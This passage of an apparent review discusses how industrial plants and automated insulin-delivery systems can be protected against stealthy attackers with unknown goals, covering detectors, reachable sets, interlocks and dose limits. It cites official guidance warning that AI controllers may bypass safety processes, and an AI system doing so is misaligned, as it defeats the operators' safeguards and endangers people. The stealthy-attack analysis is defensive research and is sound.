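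Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how much a disguise can achieve. In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B succeeds. The attacker can see how often the guard protects each target but not where the guard is at a given moment.

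A defender who knows these gains protects A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target, and the defender expects to lose 1/4. (Gan and colleagues follow the convention that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, here A.)

Now suppose the defender doesn't know the gains and learns them by trying different schedules and watching how the attacker responds. The attacker behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and protects each half the time. The attacker then attacks A, its expected gain doubles to 3/2, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2. The defender can't tell from the attacker's behaviour that it doesn't really value A and B equally.

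Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this kind of game can always do best by steering the defender towards the defence designed for the worst case. The defender could have computed that defence without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing by learning from them.

The defender can respond by deviating slightly from the obvious response to what it learns. If it protects B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who truly valued the targets equally would choose B. The impostor must also choose B to maintain its pretense, and gets only about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would have gotten by acting honestly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) finds a similar remedy for a poacher who imitates another type of poacher.

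For a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best policy under which no type gains from pretending to be another. In randomly generated games, the defender lost little by ignoring disguises until the researchers added an attacker type whose gains mirror the defender's losses, which gave the other types a reason to imitate it. The best policy recovered much of the defender's loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. When the list is unknown, they suggest a rougher policy that randomly varies which target the attacker is led to choose, so an impostor may have to attack a target it doesn't want.

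Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps pretending after the defender has settled on a schedule. They recognise that the attacker could gain more by stopping, but they leave this case out because the defender would notice and the game would become more complicated. A saboteur who needs to succeed only once has little reason to care about being noticed afterwards. The bound on the worst-case defence still holds against such an attacker, but a defence fitted to the pretended goal has no such guarantee.

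## Can an industrial plant be protected whatever the attacker wants?

An engineer can say what would damage a water tank and its pump without knowing who might want to damage them. The tank must not overflow, and the pump must not run dry. Some defences start from physical limits like these and need no prior over the attacker's goals. They range from calculations of how far an attacker could push a plant to devices that stop the process before it does harm. Each makes other assumptions, however, and those can fail.

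### How far can a hidden attacker push?

Researchers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. If the attacker knows the detector and always stays below its threshold, that share is zero by definition, which is no help in choosing between detectors. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed comparing two other quantities:

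- the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in a quantity that matters for safety
- the average time between false alarms in normal operation

One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. The calculation assumes that the attacker adapts each time the engineer changes the threshold.

Urbina and colleagues used this metric to compare two tests. A stateless test is the simple threshold on each residual described earlier. A stateful test also remembers earlier residuals. One example is the cumulative-sum method, which updates a running total

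$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b)$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ is a little larger than the average residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise does not build up.

A tank with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the monitoring software corrects its estimate of the level by the full residual after every sample. An attacker who controls the level sensor can then move the estimate away from the true level by the sum of the residuals. A stateless test with a threshold of 2 cm lets the attacker add 2 cm each time, which makes 100 cm in 50 samples. Now take a cumulative test with an allowance of 0.1 cm and a threshold of 1 cm. The running total is at least the sum of the residuals minus the allowances, so an attacker who avoids an alarm for $n$ samples must satisfy

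$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} |r_k| \;\le\; \tau + nb = 1 + 50 \times 0.1 = 6 \text{ cm}$$

The limit is the same in both directions, so it covers both an attacker who wants to overflow the tank and one who wants to empty it. But the limit grows by 0.1 cm with every sample. If 30 cm of error is enough to cause an overflow, the attacker needs 15 samples against the stateless test and 290 against the cumulative one. The cumulative test gives the operators more time, but they still have to find the error in some other way, such as by reading a gauge on the tank.

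The example also depends on a sensor with little noise. If ordinary noise averages 0.5 cm, the allowance has to be larger, say 0.6 cm, which lets the attacker move the estimate by 31 cm in 50 samples.

At SWaT, Urbina and colleagues tried to make a real tank overflow. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attack made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the reading had to be 0.3 m too low by the time it reached 0.8 m. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the stateless test allowed a large spill unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That estimate comes from only about three false alarms, because the attack-free run lasted eight hours.

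A good model of the process also limits the attacker. Another stage at SWaT adds acid to control the water's pH, and water below pH 5 damages membranes and pipes. A simple linear model with the cumulative test caught every ordinary attack that Urbina and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that a stealthy attacker could eventually take the pH below 5 with any of the models they tested, but this took more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model and less than three with the linear and simpler nonlinear models.

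The choice of controller can matter as much as the detector. In a simulated power grid, the attacker controlled the actuators that hold the frequency near 60 Hz. With a controller that reacts only to the present error, the attacker could keep the frequency too high. Adding a term that reacts to accumulated past error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, although it could first swing widely. Urbina and colleagues warn that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators, while a small lasting one can set off failures across the grid. Engineers therefore have to judge a controller by both the largest temporary deviation and the final one, since an attacker might want to cause either.

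Like other analyses of stealthy attacks, the metric doesn't cover an attacker who is willing to set off the alarm. It also fails against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, because they can send exactly the readings the model predicts while driving the plant anywhere.

### Mapping every reachable state

The metric in these experiments tracks one quantity at a time. A reachable set is more general because it contains every plant state that a stealthy attack could produce. If the set contains no dangerous state, no stealthy attacker with the assumed access can drive the plant into one, whatever the attacker's goal.

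Murguia and colleagues show how to compute an approximation for linear systems with bounded noise:

1. Write down how the plant, its controller and its estimator change from one sample to the next.
2. Replace the attacker's false data with the residual it produces. A stealthy attacker can choose any residual below the alarm threshold, so the attack becomes one more bounded disturbance.
3. Find a small ellipsoid, an oval region in as many dimensions as the plant has states, that the system cannot leave under these disturbances.
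4. Measure the distance from the ellipsoid to the critical states, the ones that threaten safe operation.

Engineers describe the critical states as $c_i^\top x \ge b_i$, where $x$ is the plant's state and each pair $(c_i, b_i)$ sets one boundary. For a tank, one boundary could mark an overflow and another a level too low for the pump, both of which are determined by the equipment.

The ellipsoid contains the true reachable set but may be larger. If it does not overlap the critical states, the plant is safe from the attacks in the model. If it does, the overlap may lie in the part of the ellipsoid that no attack can reach. Murguia and colleagues note this, although elsewhere they treat an overlap as proof that a dangerous attack exists.

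They tried the method on a small numerical system with three sensors. A negative distance means that the ellipsoid overlaps the critical states.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Distance to critical states | Volume of the ellipsoid (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sensor 1 | 8.07 | 151 |
| Only sensor 2 | 4.20 | 454 |
| Only sensor 3 | 8.60 | 219 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | −2.38 | 953 |
| Sensors 1 and 3 | 6.85 | 280 |
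| Sensors 2 and 3 | −6.67 | 2,063 |
| All three | −23.01 | 4,300 |

An operator who can fully secure only one sensor should choose sensor 2, because an attacker limited to the other two can't reach the critical states. If the operator can secure two, securing sensors 2 and 3 minimizes the volume of states the attacker can reach, but securing sensors 1 and 2 keeps the plant further from the critical states. Distance seems the better measure when the critical states are known, because reaching many harmless states does no damage.

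Engineers can also redesign the controller and the detector to shrink the set. For an attacker with sensors 2 and 3, the best redesign changed the distance between the set and the critical states from −6.67 to 9.74, which rules those states out. With all three sensors under attack, the improvement was 92%, but a small overlap remained.

The calculation must include a requirement for normal performance. Without one, the design with the smallest set ignores the sensors completely, so attacks on them have no effect but the plant is left uncontrolled.

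The defender doesn't usually know which sensors a hidden attacker controls, so Murguia and colleagues test each design against every combination. The design chosen for the worst case limits the volume to 1,538.31 whichever sensors the attacker controls. Under one set of assumed probabilities, a different design has the lowest average volume, 1,135.43, but those probabilities give no chance to an attacker with all three sensors. Planning with a prior over goals involves much the same choice, except that here the defender can inspect the network for some evidence of which sensors an attacker could reach.

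### Limits that ignore the controller

A safety limit is a bound that a device enforces regardless of what the controller or learned model outputs. Process plants often enforce their most important limits with a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. An interlock is a simpler arrangement that blocks an action under set conditions. For example, it can keep a pump from starting while its supply tank is empty.

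Devices such as interlocks act on the state of the process, so they don't have to distinguish an attack from a broken sensor or an engineer's mistake. At the Polish heat plant whose managers blamed a contractor for a shutdown, it took months to make that distinction. Interlocks also work against attackers who don't care about setting off alarms, whereas a bound on stealthy attacks doesn't cover them.

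Protection must work independently of the normal controls. The SWaT tank already had a rule to close its inlet at 0.8 m, but the rule used the reading that the attacker had falsified. A float switch that cuts power to a valve designed to close when it loses power would have stopped the same attack, unless the attacker could also tamper with the switch or jam the valve.

The switch must act early enough to leave time for the valve to close. If the brim is at height $H$, the water can rise at most $q$ per second, the valve takes $t$ seconds to close and the switch may be wrong by $e$, the trip level must satisfy

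$$h_{\text{trip}} \le H - qt - e$$

With invented values of 1,100 mm for the brim, a rise of 2 mm per second for 15 seconds, and an error of 20 mm, the highest safe trip level is 1,050 mm. The formula depends on the attacker's capabilities but not on the attacker's goal. If the attacker could open a second inlet at the same time, the engineer would have to use a larger $q$.

The same reasoning applies to a learned model that chooses the valve position. Its designers may not be able to stop every evasion attack, but these attacks can't make the model overfill a tank if the float switch overrides it. Some protections don't need a switch. Urbina and colleagues could test overflow attacks at SWaT because it has a drainage system that carries away spilled water.

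Staff may be able to run a plant by hand, using local gauges and manual valves, when its computers are unreliable. Few organisations seem ready to operate manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Manual operation can also be dangerous if the attacker has disabled the protective equipment. According to Slowik's account of the 2016 attack on Kyiv, the attackers were counting on operators to restore the power by hand without protective relays.

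### Starting from the harm

Installing limits requires a list of what to prevent. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for this called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It has four phases:

1. *Consequence prioritisation.* The organisation lists the events it could not tolerate and ranks them by severity, including the danger to people and the cost of recovery.
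2. *System-of-systems analysis.* Analysts trace the equipment, software, staff and suppliers involved in each event.
3. *Consequence-based targeting.* They plan how a saboteur could cause the event, including the access and information needed at each step.
4. *Mitigations and protections.* Engineers remove steps that the attack depends on, preferably through a physical change to the plant.

For a water company, the first phase might rank contaminated drinking water above a flooded pump room. In the third phase, the analysts assign the attacker a goal, but only to find a path to a listed event, and they repeat this for the other events at the top of the list. They don't have to decide which event a real attacker would most likely want. As in the earlier tank model, a step that several paths share is a good one to block.

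William Young and Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approached the problem through control. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use to find hazards. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. As an illustration, take the command to open a tank's inlet valve:

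| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the inlet valve |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The valve opens while the tank is full |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The valve stays shut while the pump empties the tank |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve opens after the pump has already run dry |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve stays open past the high mark |

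The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe command. Either a false level reading or a damaged sensor could cause all four. The analyst then sets constraints, such as "the inlet must be shut above 1,050 mm", and looks for ways to enforce them. In 2018, Khan, Madnick and Moulton applied STPA-Sec to the control system of industrial chillers, which supply cold water for cooling.

Both methods can miss a harm that nobody thought to list. Experts know their own plant well, but an attack elsewhere may have caused an effect they have never considered. The XPhysICS method described earlier partly addresses this by checking whether a threat documented at one plant could apply to another. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, an attack at SWaT makes a level sensor read low, and the tank overflows. The software matches this sensor to the raw-water level signal at another water-treatment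 testbed.

The match has to pass five checks, which cover the components, their roles, the stage of the process, the signals available and the rules an analyst could use to evaluate the effect. Passing them doesn't prove that the attack would work, and in this example nobody carried it out on the second testbed, but it gives an engineer a specific harm to investigate. The local experts and the software can both still miss a harm that no published record describes.

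### What standards and official guidance ask for

Industrial standards also say little about what the attacker is trying to achieve. IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems, defines security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
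| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

"Motivation" here means how hard the attacker will try, so an attacker determined to flood a tank has the same level as one equally determined to run it dry. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports that ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for road vehicles, rates how feasible an attack is by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity.

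Engineers can rank skill and access in this way, unlike goals, but the rankings may soon understate the threat. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that AI was dramatically lowering the barriers to attacks on specialised industrial systems. In the tests by ud din and colleagues, an attack that learned only from recordings of normal driving pushed a simulated car 2.51 m out of its lane while evading five intrusion detectors. Operators should probably stop relying on their plants being too obscure for most attackers.

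The main official guidance on AI in plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, and CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It wrote the guidance with other US agencies and with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises what the four principles ask of operators:

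- understand AI and the particular risks it brings to industrial systems
- consider carefully where to use it, and manage the security of its data
- set up governance that includes continuous testing, security audits and compliance with regulations
- keep humans in oversight and include AI in plans for responding to incidents

CISO Insights' *Secure by Design*, a podcast episode about the guidance, adds failsafe practices to the last of these. CISA and its partners also warn that a model of the process may drift over time and that AI may bypass safety processes. Both can happen without an attacker. A plant that adds a learned controller therefore needs a safety limit that the controller cannot change.

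Much of the recent damage required no unusual skill. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. Fixing these faults protects a plant whatever the attacker's goal, because it leaves the attacker fewer ways to manipulate the plant.

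The OT Cyber Coalition, the industry group that called for those rules, went further in November 2026. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argued that US policy on AI security should make keeping critical services running a central aim. This aim is a sensible addition to intrusion prevention, because an operator who can keep the water flowing has less need to know why someone attacked the controllers.

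### Damage inside the limits

An attacker may do harm without crossing a safety limit. Urbina and colleagues found an example when considering stealthy attacks on SWaT's pumps. To keep the residuals small, the attack would have had to switch the pumps on and off rapidly. This would have damaged the real pumps, so the researchers moved to a simulation. A limit on the water level would not have prevented the damage.

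Engineers can add a limit on the behaviour that causes the wear. Suppose a pump can tolerate six starts an hour and normally starts once an hour. A timer that enforces ten minutes between starts prevents the fastest damage. An attacker could still cause 144 starts a day instead of 24, and the pump might wear out six times as fast. A counter that triggers an inspection after 40 starts in a day would catch this.

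Someone has to recognise a harm before a new limit can be set to prevent it, and slow harm is hard to recognise. A plant may waste a little energy or produce slightly worse water for months while every reading stays within its permitted range. Regular inspections and independent measurements of the product can reveal such losses even when nobody suspects an attack, and although these checks take time, the damage also builds slowly.

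### When the safety system is the target

An attacker can also target a plant's safety system. The intruders behind Triton, for example, put malware in a safety controller. The best defense is to include some protections that can't be reprogrammed, such as a mechanical relief valve, which opens at a set pressure and has no software. The valve still needs maintenance, and someone on site could tamper with it, but an attacker on the network can't. Where a plant needs a programmable safety controller, operators can keep it off the main network and require a person to turn a physical key before anyone changes its program.

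An attacker can also exploit a working safety system. The system usually responds to danger by shutting the plant down, so an attacker who wants to interrupt production could send it a false danger signal. Making the system slower to act would hinder this attacker but help one who wants to cause an explosion.

Voting among several sensors is a way to guard against both. Suppose three sensors measure the same pressure and the attacker can falsify some of them:

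| Votes needed to shut down | Sensors needed to force a false shutdown | Sensors needed to block a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If a shutdown requires $k$ of $n$ sensors to agree, an attacker must control $k$ sensors to force one and $n-k+1$ to prevent one. With three sensors, requiring two to agree is the only rule under which no single false reading can force or prevent a shutdown. Process plants commonly use this arrangement because it also tolerates a single broken sensor. It offers little protection if one stolen password gives access to all three.

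Even a perfect voting system can't prevent every forced shutdown, because many valves move to a safe position when they lose power, so an attacker can stop the process by cutting the power. A water utility can reduce the harm by storing enough treated water to cover the interruption, and a heating network can keep a backup boiler. Operators should therefore list loss of supply among their unacceptable consequences instead of treating every shutdown as a success for the safety system.

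Automatic responses to a detector's alarms need the same care. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which the controller responded to an alarm by ignoring its sensors and relying on the expected effects of its own commands. The researchers checked whether this response to a false alarm could drive the plant into an unsafe state. This is a better test of an automatic response than counting false alarms, because an attacker may be able to cause as many as it likes.

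### The cost of a margin

Tight limits can reduce output every day in return for protection that a plant may never need. In the tank example, lowering the trip level by 100 mm gives up 100 mm of storage, which may not matter much if the tank holds water. The loss can be far greater for a chemical reactor that works best near its highest safe temperature, and its operators will be under pressure to relax or bypass the limit.

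A faster response can sometimes replace a wider margin. In the formula for the trip level, the valve's 15-second closing time accounts for 30 mm of the 50 mm margin. A valve that closes in five seconds would reduce its share to 10 mm and the total margin to 30 mm, so the operator could raise the trip level to 1,070 mm with the same protection. A more accurate switch would also reduce the margin. Both upgrades are one-time expenses, while a lower trip level reduces capacity for as long as the plant runs.

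When the operator cannot afford every improvement, evidence about the attacker's goal may help decide which weakness to fix first. But protection against lethal outcomes should not depend on that evidence, because an attacker with a different goal could still kill someone by mistake.

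## How should makers of medical control devices treat an unknown attacker?

An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin, the hormone that helps tissue absorb glucose from the blood. The system works much like the controller on a water tank. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to an app, which predicts the person's future glucose level, calculates a dose and sends a command to an insulin pump. If the app uses a neural network to make the prediction, an attacker can try to fool that network.

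Engineers can list the outcomes to prevent without knowing who might want them, as in the consequence-first methods for industrial plants. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) reports that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Preventing both is harder than protecting a tank, because an operator can shut a tank's inlet and leave it shut, but a person with type 1 diabetes always needs some insulin.

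### A false reading in each direction

Suppose, as an illustration, that a device aims for a glucose level of 110 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and that one unit of insulin lowers this person's level by 50. Ignoring food and any insulin still active in the body, the correction dose is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{reported glucose} - 110}{50}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Now let an attacker change the sensor's messages, and let the maker cap each dose at 0.5 units.

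| True glucose | Reported glucose | Units needed | Units given without a cap | Units given with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 250 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 110 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the rule predicts that 2.8 units would lower glucose by 140, which is more than the person has. The rule becomes inaccurate before glucose falls that far, but a fall close to that size could kill. The cap limits the fall to 25, which leaves the person at a healthy 85. In the second row, the attacker withholds 3.8 units that the person needs, and the cap does not prevent this.

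Even in the first row, a cap on single doses isn't enough. If the false reading persists and the device makes a new decision every five minutes, subtracting what it has already given, it will deliver five doses of 0.5 units and one of 0.3, so the person receives the full 2.8 units within 25 minutes. To prevent this, the maker has to limit the total dose over several hours.

A minimum dose would help the person in the second row but endanger anyone whose glucose really was low. No fixed limit on the dose can protect both, because the right dose depends on the true glucose level, and the attacker controls the only measurement of it.

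### Attack studies that assume an overdose

Published attacks on these systems mostly aim for an overdose. An early example, *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021), attacks a neural network that calculates insulin doses from the last 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values. Two other networks set lower and upper bounds on the dose, and a dose outside them raises an alarm. The attacker therefore tries to cause repeated doses just under the upper bound.

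Kashyap and colleagues expressed the network as linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and used a standard solver to look for the smallest input changes that would raise the dose. When the correct dose was 204 in the paper's units, changing a single input could not raise it to 210. Of the 2,701 possible pairs of inputs, 13 could push the dose to between 210 and 215, and changing all 74 inputs always worked. The attacker needs to know the network's weights, which is a lot to assume. But the study illustrates the weakness of a limit on single doses, since they worry that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one.

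*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) assumes a less knowledgeable attacker, who breaks into the Bluetooth link between the sensor and the app. This attacker can change glucose readings but can only read the other data, such as meals and past doses. The researchers mention that an attacker might withhold insulin, but their experiment tests only the overdose.

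They used records from six people with type 1 diabetes in the 2020 part of OhioT1DM, a public dataset. It covers eight weeks per person, with about 10,000 samples for training and 2,500 for testing. The commercial app they had in mind keeps its model confidential, so they attacked a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. An attack succeeded if the network predicted high glucose when the level was normal or low. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL during fasting and above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal.

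| True level | Success while fasting, least to most vulnerable patient | Success after a meal, least to most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These rates show that the network is easy to mislead, but not how often an attack would cause a dangerous overdose. The experiment doesn't calculate a dose or simulate its effect on the body. A prediction of 126 counts as a successful attack on a fasting patient, yet under the simple dosing rule above it would lead to only 0.32 units. The results also don't show how easily an attacker could hide high glucose, because the attack tool could only replace readings with high ones.

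### Training a detector on the steadiest patients

The large differences between patients suggested a defence. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the attack to 12 patients and asked whether a detector should learn from all of them. Their method has five steps:

1. Simulate the attack on each patient.
2. Score the risk at each moment as $R_t = S \times (y_t - y'_t)^2$, where $y_t$ is the normal prediction, $y'_t$ is the prediction under attack, and $S$ is a weight for how dangerous the mistake is.
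3. Join the scores into a risk profile for each patient.
4. Group patients with similar profiles.
5. Train the detector only on the less vulnerable group.

Three patients fell into the less vulnerable group. Training on them instead of all 12 raised recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, by 27.5% for a nearest-neighbour detector and by 16.8% for a one-class support vector machine. These are relative increases. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 5% for the first detector and rose by 7.5% for the second. A third detector, based on a neural network, caught every attack whether it was trained on all 12 patients or only these three.

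Elnawawy and colleagues think this works because less vulnerable patients usually have normal glucose. A detector trained on their data flags a false high reading as unusual, whereas one trained on patients with frequent highs may accept it. The explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a detector trained on less vulnerable patients could miss an attacker who wants to withhold insulin. That attacker replaces a true high reading with a normal one, which the detector has learned to accept. The study didn't test this attack.

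The danger weights also favour one goal:

| True state | State predicted under attack | Weight $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
| Normal | Low | 2 |

Suppose the predictions change by as much as the readings did in the earlier illustration. Reporting 110 as 250 then scores $32 \times 140^2 = 627{,}200$, while reporting 300 as 110 scores $4 \times 190^2 = 144{,}400$. The second error is larger but gets less than a quarter of the score. Some difference is reasonable because an overdose acts faster, but the researchers had no medical specialists to set the weights, which they list among the study's limitations. The lower weights probably had little effect on their results, since the simulated attack only pushed readings up. A maker who reused the table to compare different attacks would be relying on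 a guess about the attacker.

### Letting the model ask for any dose

Venugopalan and colleagues built GlucOS to let people use any prediction model, including one that an attacker has written. They assume the model may output any dose, and a small separate program called the BioKernel controls what the pump receives.

Every five minutes, the BioKernel gets a new glucose reading and runs two calculations. The learned model anticipates future glucose and may ask for insulin early. A simple "reactive safe model" looks only at the current reading and recent doses. The BioKernel then adds up how far the learned model has departed from the safe one over the past three hours. In simplified form, it enforces

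$$\sum_{i} (m_i - s_i) \le 3b$$

where $m_i$ is the insulin given at the learned model's request in step $i$, $s_i$ is what the safe model would have given, and $b$ is the person's background need for insulin per hour. If a request would exceed the limit, the BioKernel reduces it.

The limit is based on the idea that all correct dosing methods give about the same amount of insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. Background insulin offsets the glucose that the body constantly releases, so if the learned model gives three hours' worth too early, that glucose should gradually use up the surplus. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour (an invented figure), the model could get 2.4 units ahead. That is far more than the 0.5-unit cap in the earlier example, but it covers three hours instead of one dose. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could still cause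 low glucose.

Three other protections surround this one:

- A check on the pump's driver, the software that translates commands into signals for the pump, compares those signals with the BioKernel's orders. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, the system switches to manual control.
- A "biological invariant" compares the person's glucose with what the dosing calculations predict. If glucose falls faster than expected by at least 30 mg/dL per hour, the system stops insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual control.
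- An alert warns the user when the trend of the last 20 minutes points to low glucose within the next 15.

The team checked the critical code with machine-checked proofs. They found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the handling of user settings. The proofs cover a version of the code in another programming language, and the team translated it by hand, so translation errors are still possible.

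GlucOS assumes that the sensor, the pump hardware and the messages to and from them are trustworthy, but it considers one way to mislead the model with accurate readings. A restaurant could serve the user a carefully calculated amount of carbohydrate so that the resulting glucose readings trigger a bad dose.

### How well GlucOS worked

The first tests used 21 virtual patients in a simulator. The measure was the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which doctors recommend keeping above 70%. Without an attack, the limit cost little:

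| Dosing method | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 77.3% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Learned model, no limit | 86.6% | 85.2% | 93.5% |
| Learned model with the limit | 85.4% | 82.4% | 92.9% |

For the attack, the researchers multiplied every dose from the learned model by ten. Without the limit, average time in range fell from 88.44% to zero, and the virtual patients had low glucose the whole time. With the limit, the average was 78.22%, still below the 82.48% that the safe model achieved alone, so the limit reduces the harm from a malicious model without removing it. The paper gives no average for time with low glucose under attack with the limit in place, even though low glucose is the main danger it aims to prevent.

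Seven people then used all or part of the system. One, whom the paper calls Bob, had used it to control his insulin since November 2023. In a week with the learned model, his time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% before, and his time with low glucose fell from 0.67% to zero. The BioKernel used the learned model's command 39.9% of the time and the safe model's 27.1%, and the two agreed the rest of the time. The other six, all students, used just the alerts for two months, and their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%.

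None of these seven people was attacked, so their results show that the protections are tolerable in daily life but not that they would stop an attacker. The team instead tested a malicious driver on a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and the system caught every manipulation. A week of one man's data also can't establish that the learned model is better.

### What GlucOS does about withheld insulin

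Venugopalan and colleagues name overdose as their main concern, and most of the design reflects this.

| Protection | Too much insulin | Too little insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the learned model | Restricts how far the model can get ahead | Tested in simulation, with "similar results" but no figures |
| Check on the pump driver | Blocks added commands and switches to manual control | Notices dropped commands and switches to manual control |
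| Biological invariant | Stops insulin if glucose falls too fast | No matching response if glucose rises too fast |
| Predictive alert | Warns of low glucose | No matching warning of high glucose |

If a driver drops an order to cancel insulin, the driver check itself sends the cancellation to the pump. It never orders a missing dose, so someone who is asleep may go without insulin until they notice the alert. This is sensible because the pump can't take insulin back, and the user has more time to respond when insulin is missing.

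A false sensor reading defeats the limit whether it is too high or too low. If the true level is 300 but the sensor reads 110, neither the learned model nor the safe model calls for a correction. Because the two models agree, the BioKernel has nothing to limit. Venugopalan and colleagues describe sensor attacks as an important but separate problem.

### Monitors that look for unsafe actions

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) starts from two hazards, glucose that is too low and glucose that is too high. Its monitor sits between the controller and the pump and checks whether each command is dangerous in the person's current state. For example, stopping insulin is right when glucose is low but dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin remains active in the body.

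The monitor has 12 rules. One forbids reducing insulin when glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is low and falling. Another requires the pump to stop when glucose drops below a threshold. The form of the rules comes from medical knowledge, and the researchers learn the thresholds for each patient from simulated faults. The rules apply equally to attacks, bugs and broken parts.

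Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor with two controllers in two simulators, each with ten virtual patients. They ran 8,820 simulations of about 12 hours on each simulator, injecting faults such as frozen values and maximum doses. Without a monitor, 33.9% of runs on one simulator and 39.3% on the other led to a hazard. The monitor's F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms, was 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1. It warned about two hours before the hazard on average, at least 1.6 hours earlier than monitors based on medical guidelines or a standard model of glucose. Three machine-learning monitors gave about 40 minutes more warning but raised more false alarms.

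Early warning didn't always prevent the hazard. When the monitor also corrected commands, it prevented 54% of hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision-tree monitor with the longest warning time prevented 40.3% and caused 227 new ones, because it often changed commands that were safe. The researchers say the equipment also limited prevention, since a pump that holds only insulin can't raise glucose after an overdose.

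*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the correction. Its system uses a neural network to predict the person's glucose over the coming steps. If any prediction falls below 70 or rises above 180 mg/dL, the system has until that time to act. It plans a path back to the target range and calculates the doses needed to follow it. In simulation it prevented 92.8% of hazards without causing new ones, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only method.

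These monitors suit an unknown goal better than a cap does, because they look for both kinds of harm and can add insulin as well as withhold it. But because they can add insulin, a trustworthy sensor is even more important, and both studies assume one. If an attacker changes a true glucose reading of 110 to 250, the monitor will classify an overdose as correct and might flag a cautious controller for giving too little. In the 2021 tests, the monitor corrected for too little insulin by giving a fixed maximum dose.

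### Detecting false readings

The monitors therefore need something to check the sensor, and current research on such checks relies on invented attacks. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) describes a neural network that looks for false data in six medical signals at once. One part compares the sensors with one another, because a false oxygen reading, for example, may not fit the patient's heart rate and breathing. Another compares each sensor with its own recent past, because a slow drift may not fit the signal's usual pattern.

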